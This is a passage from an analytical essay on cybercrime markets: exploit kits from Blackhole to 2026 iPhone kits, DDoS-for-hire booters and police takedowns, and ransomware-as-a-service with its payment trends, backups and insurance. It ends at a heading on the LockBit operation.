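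The exploit kit business needed a steady supply of people with unpatched software, as some rough arithmetic shows. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that it infected 9 to 14 percent of visitors, according to Grier and colleagues, who called this evidence anecdotal. Suppose a customer bought 100,000 visits at $3 per thousand and rented Blackhole for a month, spending $800 in total. If 10 percent of visitors were infected and the customer resold access at the American price mentioned earlier, $130 per thousand machines, the income would be $1,300 and the profit $500. At 2 percent, the income would be $260, less than the price of the visits. Real customers bought visitors of mixed quality from many countries, and a skilled bank fraudster could earn far more per machine.

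KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported an estimate by the Russian security company Group-IB that Paunch had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. Even at Blackhole's lowest rate, $125 a month on a yearly licence, that income would come from only 400 customers, so the 1,000 probably included former ones. Most customers used Blackhole to build botnets with the banking malware Zeus and Citadel, which suggests that many were already in the fraud business rather than newcomers. Still, several hundred paying customers at a time is better evidence of a widening market than spam botnets provide.

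### Two arrests with different results

Russian police arrested Paunch and about a dozen associates in October 2013, and a Moscow court later sentenced him to seven years (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). Sophos (2013) reported that Blackhole had been losing ground before the arrests, and its researcher Fraser Howard expected other kits to replace it. Cisco (2014) found that the number of active kits had dropped by 87 percent since the arrest and that no clear successor had emerged.

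Paunch's arrest brought only brief relief. Shortly afterward, his former partner announced a budget of $450,000 to buy flaws for a new kit. By May 2015, Sophos was finding thousands of new pages a day that carried a kit called Angler.

Lurk, a Russian gang that allegedly stole more than $45 million from banks and companies, built Angler for its own use and began renting it out in 2013. Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) quotes the company's head of incident investigations, Ruslan Stoyanov, who suggested that the gang needed money because better security in Russian banking software had made theft harder. If so, that improvement helped make a powerful attack tool available to criminals worldwide.

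In early June 2016, Russian authorities announced the arrest of 50 people suspected of using Lurk's malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Confirms Lurk Gang Developed Angler Exploit Kit*. Angler disappeared after 7 June. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) reports that some of Angler's users moved to a kit called Neutrino, but the total exploit kit traffic the company observed had fallen 96 percent since the beginning of April.

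This time no kit took Angler's place. Loeb (2016) reported from Proofpoint's figures that kit activity was 93 percent lower in the third quarter of 2016 than in the first. Proofpoint's *Quarterly Threat Summary* (2016) describes activity as levelling off near its June rate, with a kit called RIG as the main survivor.

### Why the second drop lasted

Between the two arrests, kits began to run out of easy targets. They depended on plug-ins, which people often failed to update. Kaspersky's *Java under attack* describes a huge increase in attacks on Java over 2012 and 2013, when many users still had vulnerable programs weeks after a fix came out. By 2016, kits attacked Flash more than any other software, and more than a billion connected systems had it, according to Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016).

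Browser makers worked on several of these weaknesses over more than a decade:

- **Automatic updates.** Google's Chrome browser installed its own updates from its launch in 2008, and other browsers later did the same. This shortened the time for which a published flaw was useful to a criminal.
- **Sandboxing.** Chrome also ran web pages in a sandbox, a restricted part of the system. An attacker who took over a page then needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.
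- **Java.** Internet Explorer began blocking outdated versions of the plug-in in September 2014. Chrome dropped the interface that Java relied on in September 2015, and Firefox did so in March 2017.
- **Flash.** Browsers first made it harder for Flash to start by itself, then removed it. Adobe ended support at the end of 2020.

These changes took years, so they cannot explain why kit traffic fell by 96 percent in about ten weeks. A sudden event, such as the arrests or fear of more arrests, fits that speed better. But Angler's traffic was already dropping sharply in mid-May, before the Russian announcement, and another kit, Nuclear, collapsed at about the same time. The gang may have noticed the investigation, or the police may have started arresting people before announcing it.

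Arrests alone don't explain why kits failed to recover. The market had recovered after Blackhole, and in 2016 Neutrino and RIG were ready to take Angler's customers. But Proofpoint observed that two major groups seemed to suspend their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino, and wondered whether it worked as well as Angler. In its review of 2017, SonicWall (2018) linked kits' reduced effectiveness to most browsers dropping Flash. Most likely, arrests caused the sudden drop and browser hardening kept the trade from returning to its old size. Nobody can test this properly, because the arrests and the hardening happened within a few years of each other and each company saw only the traffic that reached its own sensors.

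### Back to persuading people

Symantec's figures for 2016, summarised by Route Fifty (2017), show that attacks through web pages fell by almost a third, while the share of emails that were malicious rose by about two thirds, from 1 in 220 to 1 in 131. Ransomware attacks grew by 36 percent. Symantec's *Email Threats 2017* (2017) reports that in the first half of 2017 a user was almost twice as likely to encounter malware by email as through an exploit kit.

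The summer of 2016 allows a more direct comparison of malicious email and exploit kits. Necurs, a botnet that sent hundreds of millions of malicious emails a day, went offline in June, just as the Angler exploit kit disappeared. Biasini, a researcher at Cisco, wrote that the internet was safer for three weeks. Large email campaigns then resumed and grew from July to September, while exploit kit activity stayed near its June low.

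Some of the growth in malicious email would have happened anyway, since it began before the kits collapsed. Ransomware gangs in particular had already found email profitable. Even so, the same types of malware spread through both kits and email, and only email recovered.

Most malicious attachments need the recipient to do something, such as opening a document and allowing it to run code. Two later methods also depend on the visitor's help, but start from a web page:

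- **Fake updates.** A hacked website shows a message that the visitor's browser is out of date. The "update" is malware. This trick exploits the habit of updating that defenders had spent years encouraging.
- **ClickFix.** A page shows a false error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. It tells the visitor to open a command window, paste in some text and press Enter. The page has already copied a command to the clipboard, and running it downloads malware.

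Neither method needs a flaw in the browser. The sandbox stops a web page from starting programs on the computer, but the user can start them, so the attacker asks the user to. Antivirus software can still recognise the malware and the operating system can show a warning, but the attacker can use a convincing page to tell the user to ignore both.

By November 2026, ClickFix was so familiar that Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, introduced a new attack on iPhones by pointing out that it needed no such command. The Symantec figures from 2016 and 2017 measure only the move to email, so they can't show how many people now fall for fake updates or ClickFix, or whether those methods infect as many people as Angler did. They do support the broader change, in which attacks depended more on people making mistakes as software flaws became harder to use.

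### Exploit kits on phones in 2025 and 2026

Kits have returned, this time aimed mainly at phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone kit that combined 23 exploits into five complete attacks. It worked on versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. The researchers followed it through three groups of users during 2025:

1. In February, a customer of a commercial spyware company used parts of it against selected targets.
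2. In summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites.
3. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited. The malware searched for bank details and passwords to cryptocurrency wallets.

Google's researchers did not know how the kit changed hands, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. The mobile security company iVerify called the attacks the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones (The Hacker News, 2026). They reached thousands of iPhones, according to *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026).

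A second kit, DarkSword, became public in March 2026. It has to take over the browser, escape the sandbox and then gain control of the core of the operating system, whereas an attack on an old Java plug-in could succeed with a single flaw (Lake, 2026, *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report*). Ukrainian officials reported that attackers had used DarkSword on hacked news and government websites (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*).

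Criminals also found cheap ways to bring in visitors. Many websites load small pieces of code, called tags, from analytics and advertising companies. When such a company closes and stops paying for its domain, anyone can buy the domain and send new code to every site that still has the tag. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) reports that attackers delivered both Coruna and DarkSword this way, through old tags on thousands of websites. In the case described in *Abandoned Analytics Domain Funnels Store Visitors to DarkSword iPhone Exploits* (Helme, 2026), the tag belonged to a defunct Czech start-up whose customers were online shops.

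Others bought advertisements. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to one operation between May and November 2026. The operation used four kits to target people in over 47 countries, and opening the advertised page on a vulnerable iPhone was enough to infect it. Pogorelec (2026), in *An Instagram ad was all it took*, describes leaked kits reaching company employees in the same way. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) covers a campaign against both iPhones and Android phones by hackers linked to a Russian espionage group.

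Unlike Blackhole, these kits do not appear to have a public price list or customer support. Coruna's users seem to have acquired copies of an expensive tool built for spying. The kits' reach also depends on people postponing updates. In January 2024, Apple fixed the browser flaw that Coruna used against its newest targets, almost two years before the fake finance sites appeared. Google's researchers found that the kit did not work on the latest version of iOS. Criminals who write exploits with AI could shorten the time people have to update.

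The attackers used deception even with an exploit kit. Some of the fake finance sites displayed a message urging visitors to come back on an iPhone, because the kit could not attack desktop computers.

Defenders have meanwhile found another way to get people to update their phones. WhatsApp will require people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). People who ignore Apple's reminders may update to avoid losing their messages.

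### Ten years from the first kit to the collapse

Exploit kits date back at least to MPack in 2006, and Blackhole made them widely affordable in 2010. Kit traffic collapsed in 2016, about ten years after MPack and six after Blackhole. Flash, by then the kits' main target, survived in some form for another four years. The response was slow, considering that a few companies controlled the browsers and plug-ins and could update them on hundreds of millions of computers.

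The defence worked well against the method it targeted. It also spread its cost over a huge number of users, who mostly had to do nothing. Websites had to replace their Flash and Java content, but no one has added up the cost. Removing a plug-in is a one-time expense, whereas email providers still have to filter billions of messages a day for spam.

Whether harm per user fell is much less certain. Web attacks declined in 2016 while malicious email and ransomware increased, and no study tracked the average user's losses through the change. By the standard of adequate adaptation, the defense against exploit kits clearly succeeded in closing one route of infection, but it has not been shown to have reduced harm to users. Attackers turned to getting people to run malicious files or commands themselves. The companies that had closed the first route could not fix this one in the same way, because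 computers are meant to run the files and commands their users choose.

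## DDoS-for-hire: attacks were absorbed but not stopped

Keeping software up to date protected computers from Blackhole and its rivals, but it does not stop a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, because the attacker only has to send more traffic than the target's connection or server can handle. Police have tried to close booters, the websites that sell these attacks, and companies with very large networks have learned to discard the traffic before it reaches their customers.

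### How a small request becomes a flood

Many booters use reflection, which makes other people's servers send traffic to the victim:

1. The attacker rents a server from a company that lets its customers send data under a false return address.
2. This server sends small requests to hundreds of ordinary machines on the internet, such as the time servers that computers use to set their clocks. Each request carries the victim's address in place of the attacker's.
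3. These machines, known as reflectors, send their replies to the victim.

The replies can be far larger than the requests, by a factor of up to 50,000 according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019). If each reply is only 50 times as large, an attacker who sends 100 megabits per second produces 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), enough to fill fifty 100-megabit home connections. The victim sees only the reflectors' addresses, which makes the attacker hard to trace.

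Some booters also use botnets that send traffic directly. Thousands of infected machines might each request a large file from a website, and they are hard to tell from real visitors.

### What booters sell, and to whom

A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. In 2018, Kopp and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment from four popular booters, whose basic packages cost $8 to $20 and premium ones $89 to $250. Ten basic attacks averaged 1.4 Gbps and peaked at about 7 Gbps. One booter promised 80 to 100 Gbps for its $178.84 premium package but delivered a peak of about 20 Gbps, roughly three times the basic peak for nine times the price. Even so, the premium attack overwhelmed the researchers' 10 Gbps connection, which was similar to that of a small or medium-sized organisation.

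*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes typical uses of DDoS-for-hire services, known as booters: players knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers disrupt online school exams. Most attacks last only five to ten minutes. Police believe most customers are minors, and many customers wrongly think booters are legal. Few take precautions. When Vu and colleagues logged visits to booter sites that police had seized, only about 2 percent of sessions came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

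The victims are mostly ordinary people too. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which home users made up 89 percent of reflection attack victims in the United States, 98 percent in Britain and 71 percent in France.

Booters are better evidence than spam botnets or exploit kits that commoditization brings in many more attackers. Blackhole had perhaps 1,000 customers. NightmareStresser, a booter that American authorities seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). One person can open several accounts or never buy an attack, so the number of attackers must be smaller. But even if only one account in a hundred belonged to a paying customer, the site would have had over five times as many customers as Blackhole.

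Few booters earn much. A large one, vDOS, made more than $600,000 in two years before police arrested its operators in 2016. PayPal closed accounts that booters used, and *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) found that losing such a convenient payment method could shrink these businesses. Only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to bitcoin, although vDOS probably stayed profitable. Booters now rely mainly on cryptocurrency, so closing their PayPal accounts can have little further effect.

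### Which interventions worked, and for how long

Collier and colleagues measured attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that look like usable reflectors and record the requests booters send them. They also collected the running attack totals that booters display on their own websites. They then used a regression model to compare weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019 with the counts expected from the season and the rising long-term trend, and found five drops that stood out.

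| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man involved in vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences one of the Mirai botnet's creators for a second time | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
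| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for unusual drops in attacks first and matched them to events afterwards, so some matches may be coincidences. They doubted the effect of the Mirai sentences because other events were disrupting the market at the time, and they found no consistent effect from court cases. Differences between countries strengthen the evidence that the takedowns had an effect. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

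The two longest effects followed events that removed many sellers at once or made them harder to find. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the trade.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a cheaper method. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the adverts ended, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly deterred new customers, by contradicting the common belief that booting was harmless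 and legal.

### Why the 2018 seizures looked different from inside the network

Kopp and colleagues studied the FBI's December 2018 operation using traffic records from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks pass data to one another. Requests to reflectors dropped steeply, and at one provider requests to time servers fell to about 40 percent of their earlier level over 30 days. But they found no significant fall in the traffic that reflectors sent to victims or in the number of systems under attack. One seized booter was popular again under a new address three days later, and its customers' old passwords still worked.

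This appears to contradict the 32 percent fall in the honeypot data. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's team, with four months of records, could not correct for the time of year. Kopp's team also counted only victims of attacks above 1 Gbps through time servers, whereas the honeypots recorded the fall mostly in attacks through directory servers, another type of reflector. The seizures may therefore have reduced small attacks on home users without much affecting the larger ones Kopp's team counted. Kopp and colleagues concluded that the operation did not help victims, because it left the reflectors in place for others to use.

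### Half the seized booters returned, then all of them

On 14 December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 they seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once. The NCA also set up fake booters that collected registrations and then warned the visitors, partly to make customers doubt that any site was safe.

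Vu and colleagues, several of whom had helped police choose the targets, used 14.4 million attack records from two honeypot networks, 32.9 million from the security company NETSCOUT, and weekly totals from 207 booters' own websites. They also logged visits to the seized domains and read the booters' Telegram channels. The table shows the study's approximate weekly attack counts before and after the first wave.

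| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters mostly use | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million |

The researchers estimated that the overall fall was 20 to 40 percent and lasted about six weeks at most. Police action may not explain all of it, because two of the four sources also recorded a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The booters' own totals were about a thousand times the honeypot counts, so they are better evidence of changes than of levels.

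Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically in under two days, and attacks did not fall significantly. Operators had become quicker at buying new domains. The returning sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than their predecessors, but attack numbers recovered. The two biggest booters had survived both waves, and small new ones supplied the rest of the attacks.

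The campaign did change some attitudes. Five years earlier, members of HackForums had mostly dismissed the police as unskilled. Now they warned one another that booting was illegal and could lead to arrest. One operator tried to sell his booter's source code, and another advertised for freelance programming work.

### The seizures of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 American authorities seized nine more DDoS-for-hire domains, while Polish police arrested four administrators. Several of the four had run sites that the Americans had seized before, according to the US Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* (2025).

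A larger operation followed in April 2026. American authorities seized eight domains, including those of two sites that each claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day, and bought search adverts like those the NCA had tried. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) reports that more than 100 booter domains have been seized to date. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that police worldwide seized 53 domains that month, arrested four people and obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts.

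The FBI seized domains used by NightmareStresser in September 2026. Customers had used the service to launch or attempt hundreds of thousands of attacks since 2022, according to the government statement in Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026). American authorities had already seized one of its domains in 2022, but it had operated under another for most of the time since. Greig noted that the Justice Department would not say whether it had arrested anyone.

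### Soaking up traffic, checking addresses and repairing reflectors

Absorbing attacks removes most of their effect without stopping them, and it has protected websites better than the seizures have. A website owner who buys protection from a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai routes visitors through that company's data centres. A flood aimed at the website then spreads across many data centres. Their equipment discards packets that fit known attack patterns, such as replies from time servers that the website never contacted, and passes real visitors on. Many booters buy the same protection because rival booters attack them. This has helped police, because a protection company can tell them who is behind a booter.

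The two other technical responses would prevent attacks at the source, but they depend on people who gain little from them.

With source-address filtering, an internet provider checks the return address on data leaving its network and discards anything whose address does not belong to the sender. If every provider did this, reflection would stop working. Internet engineers have recommended the practice since 2000. But a provider that filters protects other companies' customers, and booters need only a few providers that don't filter to stay in business. According to Vu and colleagues, police action and an industry effort since 2021 to find networks that allow forged addresses helped slow the market in the short term.

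Repairing reflectors means updating or closing the servers that answer strangers' requests with large replies. The four booters that Kopp and colleagues tested used 868 time servers, out of about 9 million they could have used. If owners repaired 99 percent of the 9 million, 90,000 would remain, over a hundred times as many as the booters used. Owners also have little reason to hurry, since someone else suffers the attack. Booters can also change methods. In the third quarter of 2026, attacks through directory servers collapsed, while attacks through the servers that look up web addresses rose by 215 percent, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

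### More attacks than ever

The largest current counts of DDoS attacks come from Cloudflare, which sells protection against them and benefits when potential customers worry about them. Its figures cover only its own network, so they can rise when it gains customers. They can also rise when attackers split one attack into many short ones.

| 2026 | Attacks that flood a network connection | Attacks above 1,000 Gbps |
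|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April to June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July to September | 18.2 million | 251 |

The Hacker News attributes the growth in the total to booters. The first-quarter figure of 130 is the 935 that Cloudflare (2026) counted for the first half of the year minus the second quarter's 805.

The biggest attacks have also grown. Kopp and colleagues saw one victim receive 602 Gbps in 2018. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare reported an attack that peaked at 29,700 Gbps. It came from Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated one to four million infected devices (heise online, *New DDoS peak value*). An attack in the next quarter reached 31,400 Gbps, which Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* calls a record.

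In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted Aisuru and three other large botnets. Attacks above 1,000 Gbps rose sixfold in the next three months and fell only in the three months after that. The Hacker News treats the operation as the likely reason for the drop, but the delay weakens that case. The later collapse of the directory-server method is at least as good an explanation, because Cloudflare found that reflection through directory servers and address-lookup servers had driven much of the earlier surge.

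### How volume can rise while harm stays small

A protection company's network has to be big enough for the largest attack, so small attacks barely matter to it. Short attacks below 1 Gbps tripled in the third quarter of 2026, when Cloudflare faced about 8,200 attacks an hour. If each had lasted five minutes at a full 1 Gbps, about 690 would have been under way at any moment, with combined traffic of 690 Gbps, or about 2 percent of the record attack.

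Attackers have little reason to stop when their attacks are absorbed. On an unlimited monthly plan, a failed attack costs the customer nothing extra, and many customers are not after money. Absorbing attacks therefore lowers the damage from each one but hardly reduces the number of attempts. It may also push attackers towards unprotected targets.

Home connections are the most obviously exposed. Someone playing an online game cannot easily route all their traffic through a protection company, so they depend on their internet provider to filter the attack. Most booter attacks are strong enough to cut off a household, and Cloudflare's counts don't show how often this happens because those households are not its customers. Larger organisations can be exposed too. Greig reported that an attack in August 2026 on the infrastructure behind several Norwegian government services disrupted them for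 more than a day.

### Adequate for websites, unproven for households

Websites behind a large protection network have had an adequate defence for years. By 2013, about three years after booters reached the general public, Cloudflare had absorbed an attack of nearly 300 Gbps on Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. Defences against exploit kits took far longer to catch up. Some companies offer basic protection for free, while larger customers pay. The main drawback is dependence on a handful of companies, which now carry a large share of the web's traffic. No one has compared the total cost of protection with the harm it prevents, but the fee is often worth paying for a business that loses sales whenever its website is down.

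The evidence does not support the same conclusion for home users. They make up most of the victims of reflection attacks, and the main protection police have given them is a few weeks with about a third fewer attacks. A single attack usually cuts off internet access for minutes, so the harm to each person may be small, but nobody has measured whether that harm is rising.

Protection companies succeeded because they could sit between attacker and target, recognise a flood without relying on the target's judgement, and charge for the service. Nobody paid internet providers to block forged addresses, or the owners of reflectors to repair them. Reflection attacks still work a quarter of a century after engineers recommended address filtering.

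## Ransomware-as-a-service: how organisations, insurers and police responded

Unlike many booter customers, ransomware gangs want money, and they usually earn nothing unless the victim pays. A much smaller share of victims pay now than in 2019, yet gangs name more victims than ever.

### Who does what in an attack

A ransomware attack can involve several people who never meet:

1. An initial access broker breaks into an organisation's network and sells the way in.
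2. An affiliate uses that access to explore the network, copy valuable files, disable backups and run the program that encrypts everything.
3. A developer supplies the program and runs the gang's website, where it publishes stolen files.
4. A negotiator bargains with the victim over the price. Sometimes the affiliate does this. Many victims hire a negotiator of their own.
5. A launderer moves the ransom, usually paid in cryptocurrency, through a series of accounts and turns it into ordinary money.

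The affiliate normally keeps most of the ransom. LockBit, the most active gang of 2022, left its affiliates 80 percent, according to the American prosecutors who charged its alleged leader in May 2024. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, which earned $91 million. That averages about $53,000 per attack, including those where the victim paid nothing. At an 80 percent share, the affiliate would get roughly $43,000 of that and the developer $11,000.

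Access to hacked networks has become cheap. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that the brokers who sell this access received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware gangs took in $820 million. The security firm Darkweb IQ, quoted in the same report, found that the average price of access to one victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Much of this cheap access is of limited use, and control of a large company's whole network is still expensive. Even so, an affiliate who bought access to ten victims at $439 each for every ransom collected would spend only about 7 percent of the median payment, which was almost $60,000 in 2025.

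### From locked files to threatened leaks

Early ransomware mostly hit individuals. One strain, CryptoLocker, spread partly through a large botnet, which police in several countries shut down in 2014. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) describes how investigators found a database of about 500,000 victims and helped set up a website where people could recover their files for free. The operation ended CryptoLocker, but competing strains multiplied, and their developers copied one another's better ideas for extracting money.

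An organisation with good backups can restore its files without paying. From late 2019, gangs responded by copying data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. Some later stopped encrypting files. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces theft without encryption to the Cl0p gang, which in early 2021 used an unpublished flaw in a file-transfer product to steal data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, estimates that close to 25 percent of those organisations paid and that Cl0p earned tens of millions of dollars. By 2025, according to Veeam, the backup company that owns Coveware, attackers planned to steal data in 94 percent of incidents.

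Stealing data without encrypting anything takes less work, and it can start with a phone call. The Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms, poses as IT support on the phone and persuades staff to hand over passwords or control of a computer. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that members of the group have also walked into offices posing as IT support and copied files from the firm's machines. In the second quarter of 2026, phishing and other social engineering were the most common way attackers got into the networks of Coveware's clients.

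### A change of business model

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that ransomware grew through better business methods, with little new technology. The attacks of the late 2010s reused much of what banking malware had done for nearly a decade, but criminals made money from them differently. Gangs moved from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms, and had people run each attack and set the demand to suit the victim. Criminals specialised, and some gangs organised themselves almost like companies. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect payments. Gangs also built brands, since a victim is more likely to pay a gang known for keeping its word.

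Most of these changes affected the later terms of the profit formula. Larger victims and tailored demands increased the net take, brands raised the conversion rate, and cryptocurrency made cashing out easier. This helps to explain why ransomware parts sold slowly on the anonymous markets, since they were worth little to anyone who could not also turn an intrusion into a payment.

Lyne and MacColl conclude that access to victims does not limit the ransomware business. When Cl0p stole data relating to more than a thousand organisations through a flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer software, it seemed to struggle to handle so many victims at once. The falling price of access supports their conclusion. However, Chainalysis found that ransom payments and the number of named American victims both rose in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access brokers. This is a correlation within a single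 year, but it suggests that more access still leads to more attacks.

Their commentary does not quantify how much each change contributed. Cryptocurrency is also a new technology, so their claim fits the techniques for breaking into computers better than the business as a whole. They argue more broadly that criminals innovate when they lose an old source of income, as the gang behind the Angler exploit kit seems to have done. They expect AI to change ransomware slowly for the same reason, and note that people still directed the recent JadePuffer attack, which used an AI agent.

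### Payments, payment rates and leak sites

Chainalysis adds up the money that reaches cryptocurrency wallets it can connect to ransomware gangs. It learns of these wallets from ransom notes, dark web posts and companies that help victims, according to the security training organisation SANS. Its totals leave out payments to unknown wallets, so they grow as investigators identify more wallets. The estimate for 2024 has risen from $813 million to $892 million, and the 2025 figure may pass $900 million. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, argues that large undercounts are likely because companies like Chainalysis report only what they can prove with more than 99 percent accuracy.

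Coveware reports the share of its clients who pay ransoms. Its figures therefore leave out organisations that restored their systems without help and those that paid quietly on their own. Its owner sells backup software and so gains when companies believe that backups are better than paying ransoms.

Gangs name their victims on leak sites, mostly those who have refused to pay. Gangs can lie or list an old victim again. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that one gang posted a batch of apparently old cases in July 2026. Trackers' counts also differ. For the third quarter of 2026, the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims, GuidePoint Security counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware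 Attacks*).

The table's 2019 payment rate comes from Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, the 2024 and 2025 rates from ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025), and the latest rate from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) gives the number of leak-site posts for 2025. The 2026 number is the sum of Check Point's third-quarter count and the 4,641 victims Bitdefender counted in the first half of the year, as reported in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

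| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Coveware clients who paid | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | about 85% | – |
| 2023 | $1,250 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $892 million | 28% (first quarter) | – |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 23% (third quarter) | nearly 8,000 |
| 2026 | – | just over 20% (third quarter) | about 7,500 (nine months) |

The payment total for 2023 was a record. Payments had also fallen in 2022, so two years of decline do not guarantee a third.

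Leak-site counts can rise while payments fall, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies a year and name every one that refuses to pay. If 60 pay in the first year and 25 in the second, the sites list 40 names and then 75. If the average ransom also doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, total payments fall only from $6 million to $5 million. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025, when claimed victims rose by 50 percent, the median payment more than quadrupled and total payments fell by 8 percent. Income per named victim fell by almost 40 percent, partly because more refusals appeared on the sites.

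Survey results differ from the negotiators' figures. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted had paid, close to the average of the previous few years. A Proofpoint survey found that 54 percent of victims worldwide had paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Chainalysis' estimate of the payment rate fell from 63 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, but Coveware had already measured 28 percent in early 2024.

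One reason for the gap is that Sophos' question covers only organisations whose files were encrypted, which have the most to lose by refusing to pay. Coveware also counts victims who only had data stolen, and just 15 percent of those paid in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the long fall in Coveware's rate may therefore come from the shift towards data theft, and victims facing encryption may not have become much more willing to refuse.

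### Backups and insurance

Backups let victims absorb an attack by restoring their data without the criminals' key. Arete, a company that helps victims recover, told Chainalysis that fewer victims pay because more of them have better backups and software that can stop an intruder partway through an attack.

Backups don't stop gangs from leaking stolen data, and victims learned that paying doesn't guarantee secrecy either. When police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In 2026, someone leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which named several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. A company that pays can't verify that the gang has deleted its data or will keep the breach secret, and paying rarely frees it from the legal duty to report the breach. Coveware now expects some gangs to return to simpler disruption,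 such as encryption, because income from data theft has become unpredictable.

After heavy losses around 2020 and 2021, many insurers raised premiums and began to ask companies for safeguards such as offline backups and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It is unclear how much this reduced attacks, because companies had other reasons to improve their security in the same years.

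Insurance can also make paying easier. Trent (2026) argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that insurance, recovery services and quiet payments have turned extortion into a stable business. GuidePoint's cases weaken that argument a little. Many of its clients carry insurance, yet the share who paid fell from half of 18 clients in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21 percent of 29 a year later, or from about nine payments to six. But the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, so the total fell only from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. Hinton notes GuidePoint's warning that its cases tend to be severe and are only one data point.

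### The operation against LockBit

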